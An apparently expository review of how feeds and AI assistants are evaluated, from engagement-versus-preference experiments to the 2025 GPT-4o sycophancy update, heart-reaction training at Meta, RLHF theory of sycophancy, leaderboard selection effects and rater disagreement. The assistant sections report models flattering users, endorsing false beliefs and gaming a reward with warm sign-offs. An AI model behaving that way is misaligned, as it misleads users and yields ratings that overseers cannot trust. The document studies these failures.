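People may judge ten tweets differently from a feed they have used for months. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement, which supports the platforms' own findings about ranked feeds. It also made users' political opinions more conservative, which engagement figures do not measure.

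Another experiment took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own ranking algorithms. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises the study, which William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

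- The engagement feed showed posts that people were likely to engage with, in imitation of feeds on X and Meta's platforms.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The diversified feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to constructive conversation.

The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly more than other participants.

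In weekly surveys after the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Brady cautiously concludes that reducing toxicity kept the experience comparable and improved it in some respects. Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks around an election are not typical, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result on larger platforms in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For up to six months around the same election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either kept the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or applied one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged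 stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both. The fifth added news from credible sources.

In the researchers' planned analysis of the five alternatives together, people spent on average 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Their dislike of the other party relative to their own fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD.

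This last figure is evidence for engagement ranking, because it comes from what users said rather than from their clicks. The decline came mainly from the added news (0.068 SD) and the posts that challenged stereotypes (0.064 SD). The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones caused no significant decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, that posts contradicting their preconceptions may have been unpleasant, and that the replacements may have pushed out posts they valued.

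The researchers chose the alternatives for their likely benefits to society, and none ranked posts by what users had said they wanted. People can dislike a feed that is good for society, so the results do not show how users would react to a feed ranked by their own stated preferences.

The two experiments also compared their new feeds with different baselines. Brady's team built its own engagement algorithm, while Stray's team used the platforms' algorithms, which companies had tuned over years of tests. Brady's baseline may have been easier to outperform. Stray's team also had less control, since its extension worked only on desktop computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

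The extra time on X suggests that its algorithm was not already achieving the most engagement possible, so at least some changes could improve other outcomes without reducing the time people spend there. If it had been, any change to the algorithm would have reduced engagement.

### Content on which the two criteria agree

Engagement and stated preference conflict most clearly on political and toxic posts, and are often closer for other material. Users in the Twitter audit probably preferred the algorithm's non-political choices, and records from a news app show moderate agreement on broad topics.

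In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed six months of records from a mobile news app whose users state which categories interest them. For 77.22% of the 698 users with enough data, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests.

Some of that agreement comes from the popularity of a few categories. When Park randomly swapped the lists of interests among users, agreement was still 61.54%. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does gives (77.22 − 61.54) / (100 − 61.54), or 0.41. Stated interests therefore contain information about what people click on, but much less than the uncorrected 77.22% suggests.

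Agreement was lower across the full range of topics. Park used the Jaccard index to compare each user's stated interests with her three most-clicked categories. The median score was 0.2, which a user would get if she listed three interests and only one was among her three most-clicked categories. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 for the exchanged lists. The average rose to 0.30 among users with at least five clicks and 0.31 among those with at least ten. Many users had clicked on too few articles to reveal a pattern, but the score barely improved beyond five clicks, so missing data cannot explain all of the mismatch.

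Clicks in this app are also an uncertain measure of preference. About 65% of them came from headline sections, where an article's prominence may have mattered as much as its topic. Only 11.29% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's personalised recommendations, compared with 9.13% expected from lists drawn at random from the same day's recommended articles. The records do not show whether the user saw the list before clicking or read the article afterwards.

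The recommendations also covered a wider range of topics than people read. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Part of this gap arises because people have far fewer clicks than recommendations, but clicks were still more concentrated when Park compared equal numbers of each. An evaluator who looked only at the recommendations would overestimate how varied people's reading was.

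Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, also found agreement between survey answers and behaviour, this time for short videos at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Viewers engaged more than average with videos they said they were satisfied with, and less than average with those they said they were dissatisfied with. This agreement holds only on average, so people may still watch particular videos to the end and regret it.

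### Training a video feed on rare questionnaires

Milli and colleagues say that engagement remains the main target for ranking because survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, and they can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond. A million views therefore yield at most about 100 answers.

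If developers simply added these answers to the rest of the training data, they would have almost no effect. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its scores, and millions of behavioural records would swamp the few adjustments that the answers called for. Li and colleagues deal with this by giving the questionnaires their own part of the model. Training then involves three goals:

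- The main part learns from behaviour. For each pair of videos, it learns to give a higher score to the one that behaviour favours.
- A smaller part learns from the questionnaires, by scoring videos that satisfied people above videos that did not. Behavioural data cannot change its parameters, and the questionnaire goal cannot change the main ones.
- A third goal transfers the result. It pushes the main part to put satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, and pushes harder when the main part separates a pair less clearly than the questionnaire part does.

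The first two goals use the same formula for the error on a pair of videos, where the data favour video i over video j:

error = −log σ(score of i − score of j)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model scores i one point above j, the error is 0.31. If it puts them the wrong way round by one point, the error is 1.31, so training changes the parameters to correct the order. The total error to reduce is:

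total = behaviour error + λ₁ × questionnaire error + λ₂ × transfer error

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the questionnaires matter, and choosing such weights is a separate problem. Only the main part ranks videos for users, but one of its inputs is the output of part of the questionnaire model.

Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service, on 5.1% of traffic. The table shows the changes from the existing model.

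| Measure | First part of the service | Second part of the service |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Shares | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together. The platform test in *Retentive Relevance*, which added predicted survey answers to a ranking system, had a similar outcome. Neither result shows that the two criteria always agree, because a company is likely to adopt and publish a change that improves both, and may abandon one that raises satisfaction but lowers watch time.

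The cause of the gains at Kuaishou is less certain. The new system added extra components as well as questionnaire data, and the live test compared it only with the existing model. Some of the additional watch time may have come from the larger model, not the questionnaires. A third group with the same components but no questionnaire data would have separated the two effects.

The gains in survey answers are also weaker evidence than they look, because the system was trained on answers to the same question. The service may have improved, or the system may have become better at finding videos that the few people who answer surveys approve of. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so viewers who skip a video immediately never see it. Retention is less closely tied to the training goal, but it rose very little.

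A longer test with a different survey would help. Stray and colleagues note that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, far longer than Kuaishou's test. To choose their survey questions, they also draw on *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review of industry experience that Cunningham and others first released in 2024. Answers to questions about people's experiences over the previous two weeks tend to change more readily with ranking than answers to broad questions about their attitudes. Kuaishou could ask viewers about their last two weeks on the app and compare the answers under the old and new systems.

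## User approval and expert judgement of AI assistants

Someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule or a quarrel with her sister may like the answer without knowing whether it is right, whereas Kuaishou viewers could tell whether they had enjoyed a video. Developers still measure users' approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, emoji reactions and choices between two answers, and use it to compare versions and train new ones. Specialists who test an assistant before release sometimes disagree with users. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

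### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

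The update had gone through four kinds of review before launch:

- Offline evaluations scored it on stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Safety evaluations checked for misuse and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- An A/B test gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs, their choices between answers and their usage with those for the old version.

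The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

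The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI uses several such reward signals together during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write high-scoring answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the developers add the thumbs score to the primary score with a weight of 0.6, the honest answer gets 11 points and the flattering one 11.4. The flattering answer now ranks first, even though the thumbs signal has less weight than the primary signal.

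OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the problem may have come from combining them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit. He finds it obvious why a frustrated user presses thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

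OpenAI proposed two kinds of remedy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy still relies on users' approval but measures it later. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI announced new launch rules that let expert judgement overrule users' approval. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers.

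### Goodhart's law

OpenAI had good reason to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a measure that tracks a goal well can stop tracking it once someone tries to maximise the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a model wasn't trained on ratings, its popular answers may well be better on average, but a model trained to earn a thumbs-up can find ways to do so without giving better answers.

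Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) reported figures for a similar case in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to messages from the company's chatbot, after first checking that hearts were a reasonable proxy. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week. If 50% of users would otherwise be active, that means about 52% are.

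The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not optimised for hearts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it had received from live users, which is excellent by the usual standards for a proxy.

Finally, Han and colleagues used predicted hearts as a training goal. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. However, scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive and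 bubbly tone. They also found that a model trained too heavily for hearts kept ending its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Versions with higher predicted scores did receive more hearts, but hearts were an unreliable sign of a good answer. People often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, so the model could earn them with a warm ending. Users also seldom react well to a refusal, so the reward model penalised some appropriate refusals.

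Hearts are also rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. If the test started from a similar rate, the 28% increase was from about 10 to 13 hearts per 10,000 messages, which shows little about what most users thought. The helpfulness score was itself a model's prediction of paid annotators' preferences, so its fall does not prove that the answers got worse. The repeated farewells are still a fault, because they add nothing to an answer.

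### How training enlarges a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's choices through a reward model. They consider a user who reveals a false belief and an assistant that either agrees with it or corrects it. In an idealised version of RLHF, the chance of each possible answer changes as follows:

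new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

The number β represents how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the user before training. Let A be the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, and C the average over the correcting ones. The share that agree after training is:

new share = pA / (pA + (1 − p)C)

The share rises exactly when A is greater than C. If training is gentle, agreement increases when the agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than the others. The table shows three invented cases in which the assistant agrees 30% of the time before training.

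| Rewards | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers score 1, corrections 0 | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| Agreeing answers score 0, corrections 1 | 30% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| One agreeing answer in ten scores 3 and the rest 0, corrections 1 | 30% | 26% | 31% | 71% |

In the last case, the corrections score higher on average (1 against 0.3), and gentle training makes the assistant more accurate. Harder training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which are the few agreeing answers that score 3. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or stopped checking after a short training run, would miss the problem.

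The size of the increase also depends on the starting share. With the rewards in the first row and a β of 1, an assistant that initially agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 2.7% of the time, compared with the rise from 30% to 54% in the table. A model that reliably corrects false beliefs before this stage would therefore worsen less under the same rewards.

The rewards come from people's choices. In the standard method, called the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often people should prefer one to the other:

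P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of first − reward of second))

A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. How often agreeing answers win does not determine whether they have a higher average reward than corrections, because the average also depends on the margin of each win or loss. Suppose agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections with 60% of the votes each, but the tenth correction is so clear that it gets 99% of the votes. Agreeing answers then get 54% of all votes, but their average reward is slightly lower.

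Raters might prefer agreement with a user's false belief because they find it kinder, even when they know the belief is false, or because they hold the same belief themselves. The second reason should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as is always the case with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the questions produces more sycophantic models than training on other people's ratings. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman making much the same point. Neither source reports a fair test, in which both groups would rate the same answers.

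Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user challenge the assistant's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting answers did for the rest.

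Next, the researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This result is almost certain if the rewards still favour the same kind of answer on each question, so the experiment mainly tests whether they do. The researchers had measured the earlier rewards on answers that a different model wrote under instructions to agree or correct. The experiment shows that those measurements also predict what happens to answers written without such instructions. A model that had gone through full RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

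The same theory suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is log(A / C) / β. In the first row of the table this is exactly 1 point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps the share at 30%. The penalty does not remove agreement already present before training. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including implied agreement, and a model under training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

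### People who prefer the flattering adviser

An annotator loses nothing by preferring an agreeable answer to someone else's question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on people who received the flattery themselves. The experiments had 2,405 participants and examined how an assistant's agreement affects people in a dispute.

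Two of the experiments used imaginary disputes based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers picked four posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. Each participant imagined being the writer and read a reply that agreed with either GPT-4o's judgement or the forum's. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the assistant to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

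The table shows how the agreeing reply affected participants in the first experiment with imaginary scenarios and in the live conversations, as reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants' answers | Imaginary dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
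| I should apologise, put things right or change | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| I would use this assistant again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

An evaluator who ranked the two assistants by users' ratings would choose the agreeing one, which left people more certain of themselves and less willing to reconcile. Participants also trusted it more. They called it objective, fair and free from bias about as often as other participants said this about the critical one, so they do not seem to have noticed that it was flattering them. Neither a friendlier style nor telling participants that the reply came from a person made a significant difference to how much the replies changed people's views of the dispute.

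The design leaves some doubt about how much people like flattery. The live experiment compared the flatterer with an assistant instructed to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. An honest adviser would sometimes side with the user and would usually criticise more gently. Participants may have been marking down an unfair critic, and without a balanced assistant for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much each of the two moved their opinions.

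No one independently judged who was right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, in which case the agreeing assistant gave them good advice. The imaginary disputes have a verdict, but it comes from the top comment on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues report whether participants intended to apologise and did not follow up on what they did. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people's ratings do not reflect a large effect on their judgement, but weaker evidence that the effect harmed them.

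### When agreement is the right answer

An assistant is not at fault for agreeing with a user who is right, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account when they looked for sycophancy in people's choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. An LLM grader first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In 92% of 299 test cases, the grader and most human labellers gave the same verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate.

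They applied the grader to three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains choices by crowdworkers who acted as the user. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and aims to represent diverse values. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

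| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chose the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

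Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that assistants learn to flatter from people who like flattery. The last row is an exception for Chatbot Arena, whose visitors favoured agreement most on the kind of question that Cheng and colleagues studied. On the same kind of question, Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The collections differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these explains the different results.

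Training can amplify a weak preference. When two answers in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36 in the Bradley–Terry model. If agreeing with a false belief earned the same extra reward, Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts that training would raise agreement from 30% to 38% at a β of 1, and to 72% at a β of 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so the size of the effect in practice remains an open question.

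Replacing human raters with an LLM judge does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model using an LLM judge whose scoring instructions were based on values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. One set of instructions rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. When the values were picked at random, the difference was sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other.

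Assistants also tend to agree more with a user they know something about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse in ChatGPT. An evaluator who tests an assistant without profiles or memory may therefore underestimate how sycophantic it is with regular users.

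### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena's votes also produce a public ranking of models. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one. Hiding the names prevents a company's reputation from influencing the vote. The site then converts the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale borrowed from chess ratings. On the usual version of that scale, the chance that A beats B is:

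P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between the two. A model does not have to be compared with every other model, because its results against some can be used to predict how it would do against the rest. This depends on the votes being a fair sample of each model's results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that Chatbot Arena did not treat companies equally. The site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period studied.

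The best of several scores is partly a matter of luck. If ten equally good versions have measured scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 15 points above their true level. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own models on the site and report that a company could gain from multiple entries even if the models were identical. Cohere has an interest in the dispute because its models compete on the same leaderboard, but this does not affect the statistical argument. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, published several replies. Publishing the scores of all the versions tested would largely remove the problem.

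Private testing also lets a company choose the version whose manner voters like best. Voters do prefer that version, but it may not be a better assistant. They may favour a long answer because it is thorough or only because it looks thorough. An analyst can add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. If one model's lead disappears, the lead came from length or from something that goes with it, such as useful detail. The adjusted ranking may therefore underrate a model whose answers are long because they contain useful detail.

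Attempts to remove a bias toward long answers can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models would choose right answers over wrong ones to school mathematics problems. The right answers came in a short version of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older model was much more likely to choose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, gave padded answers lower scores and sometimes chose a short wrong answer. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it expressed doubt, which would reward an assistant for hiding its uncertainty.

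A ranking by votes can differ from a ranking by correctness even when nobody manipulates the votes. Suppose model X answers 90% of questions correctly and model Y 80%, with independent errors. When only one model is right, voters notice a quarter of the time and vote for that model. Otherwise they vote on style, and 60% prefer Y's. Y then wins 58% of the votes, a lead of about 57 Elo points. If voters noticed every case in which only one model was right, Y would still win 52%, because both models are right in most comparisons and style decides those votes. Missed errors therefore explain only part of Y's lead. The rest remains even with better-informed voters because a vote based on a small difference in style counts as much as one based on a wrong answer.

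User votes may be the better guide for a developer choosing a model to write birthday messages, but a test of correctness should come first when users will act on the answers without checking them.

### What users notice and experts miss

The events of April 2025 are also an argument for listening to users. OpenAI missed the extent of the problem in its review but recognised it within two days of the full launch by monitoring early use, including user feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and no team of testers could try everything they did with it. OpenAI says it had not paid enough attention to how many people had begun asking for deeply personal advice.

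User feedback can contribute to a bad update and also help reveal the problem, depending on how it is used. Suppose an update makes 99 conversations in 100 slightly more pleasant and one much worse. Average approval will probably rise, so the A/B test will favour the update. A larger test would only measure that average more precisely, but someone who reads the complaints will find the conversation that got much worse.

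Separating the results by type of request would also help. Lambert asks what would follow if the withdrawn model had been far better for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Users would then have been right to approve of it in most conversations, although the testers would have been right about some of the most serious ones.

Expert impressions come from a few people, who may share the company's tastes. Han and colleagues similarly complain that paid annotators' guidelines may not reflect what users care about. In OpenAI's case, the testers' unease was vague, and hindsight makes it look more decisive than it was. Lambert says that models often feel odd and that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them. To decide how much weight such warnings deserve, a developer would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, but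 OpenAI's account does not include this information.

Another objection is that researchers who claim to measure sycophancy rarely ask people about it. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from 2022 to 2024 and found five common methods, such as asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer or giving the model a user's biography. None of the studies measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. A model that abandons a correct answer when challenged might be sycophantic or might just be unreliable. The paper recommends a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", unless a study measures human perception.

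The objection is fair to many of the automated tests, including the "Are you sure?" questions that Shapira and colleagues used, but it applies less to Cheng and colleagues' study, which measured how people responded to the answers. That study also shows a limit to Batzner and colleagues' remedy, because participants were as likely to call the flattering assistant objective as the critical one. If people don't notice flattery, asking them whether an answer is sycophantic will miss the most important cases.

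Researchers might learn more by contacting the participants in the live experiment a few months later, asking whether they had made up with the other person, and having them rate the same advice again. If the ratings of the agreeing assistant fell and those of the critical one rose, that would be evidence from the users themselves that their first approval was mistaken. If the ratings stayed the same, critics of user approval would need another reason to overrule it.

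## Disagreement among human judges

An evaluator who trusts people's judgements more than clicks or hearts still has to decide what to do when two people judge the same output differently. One of them may have made a mistake, or they may have answered different questions or have different tastes.

### Why raters disagree

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, by Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), eight academics who study search relabelled passages that search systems had returned for 43 queries. Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous queries. The query "dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or about a film of that name. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one rater imagined someone who wanted to know how this speech disorder would affect a sibling. Another, who imagined a medical reader needing only the specific types,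 rejected nearly every passage. Raters also lacked knowledge of some topics, and those from outside the United States struggled with queries about American matters.

In any long task, raters may disagree because one of them misreads a passage or presses the wrong key. They may also differ in taste or values, and those differences remain even when everyone is careful, well informed and answering the same question. Ellis and colleagues give the example of Paul Anka and Alanis Morissette, who are both from Canada. A Canadian cultural nationalist might consider that the most important fact about them, while another listener might find them nothing alike.

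| Source of disagreement | Do more raters remove it? | Do better instructions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Mostly, because random errors cancel out | Only a little |
| Ambiguous question | No, they only show how many people read it each way | Yes, if the instructions say which reading to use |
| Missing knowledge | Only if enough of the new raters have the knowledge | Only if the instructions supply it |
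| Taste or values | No, they only measure the split more precisely | No, though raters can agree to apply somebody else's standard |

The effect of adding raters is easy to calculate. In *Toward a cognitive framework of expert singing-voice evaluation in bel canto pedagogy*, four evaluators rated 20 participants. The reliability of a single evaluator's ratings was 0.404, on a scale where 1 means that the ratings reflect only differences between the participants. The reliability of the four evaluators' average was 0.731. The standard formula for the average of k raters, each with reliability r, gives the same result:

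reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (4 × 0.404) / (1 + 3 × 0.404) = 0.73

Ten evaluators would bring it to 0.87. The average becomes more repeatable, but any two evaluators still disagree as much as before.

Evidence on instructions is less encouraging than the table suggests. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) cites a study in which more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors. It also describes an analysis of labels that participants in a legal search contest had appealed. Most of these labels clearly violated the written guidelines. The sample is biased because participants appealed only when they thought the error was beyond argument, but longer guidelines will not help raters who ignore them.

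Parry and colleagues also wrote out what the searcher wanted for three of their queries and had raters label the passages again. Raters still agreed much less on the query that had caused the most disagreement before. Three queries are too few to settle the matter, but raters can evidently also disagree about how to interpret the instructions.

### Kappa and alpha

The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

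kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table below shows figures from *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* for two sets of assessors who judged documents for the same 48 search topics. Each figure is an estimated percentage of all the documents.

| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: relevant | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
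| First assessor: not relevant | 4.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Total | 9.0 | 91.0 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 4.2 + 87.0 = 91.2% of the documents. If each had assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as their actual labels, they would have agreed on 0.082 × 0.090 + 0.918 × 0.910 = 84.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.912 − 0.843) / (1 − 0.843), or 0.44.

If both assessors had instead called half the documents relevant and still agreed on 91.2%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.82, with the same number of conflicting judgements. The actual kappa of 0.44 is still a warning sign, because the two assessors agreed on only about a third of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. But the table itself is a better source for an evaluator who needs to know how often two labels conflict.

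Kappa also depends on the number of grades. In Parry and colleagues' study, Fleiss' kappa for three raters ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 with four grades of relevance. When the researchers merged the same labels into two grades, it rose to between 0.31 and 0.44.

Foster, Mauch and Dixon (2014), in *Sequential Complexity as a Descriptor for Musical Similarity*, compared 509 ratings of song pairs, made under controlled conditions, with web users' ratings of the same pairs on a five-point scale. The two ratings were identical for 32% of the pairs and within one point for 72%. Ordinary kappa, which counts near misses as complete disagreement, is only 0.11 for these data.

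Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the evaluator measures disagreement by the squared difference, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha for the same song ratings is then 0.31. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

Neither statistic measures the quality of the labels, because careful, honest raters with different tastes will produce a low value, and raters who share a misconception will produce a high one.

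### The most that one answer key can match

No fixed answer key can match everyone when raters disagree. Suppose they answer yes or no to ten items, and split 90 to 10 on six of them and 60 to 40 on the other four. The best possible key gives the majority's answer every time. It matches 90% of raters on the first six items and 60% on the rest:

ceiling = (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.78

A program that gives everyone the same answers can therefore match the average rater at most 78% of the time. Two raters picked at random would agree 82% of the time on the first six items (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% on the other four, or 70% overall. If yes and no were equally common across the ten items, 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.40, even if no rater had made a mistake. A program can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by learning the majority view.

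If evaluators count the majority's answer as correct, a program can score 100%, which removes the ceiling. But that score doesn't show that four in ten people would reject the program's answers to four of the items.

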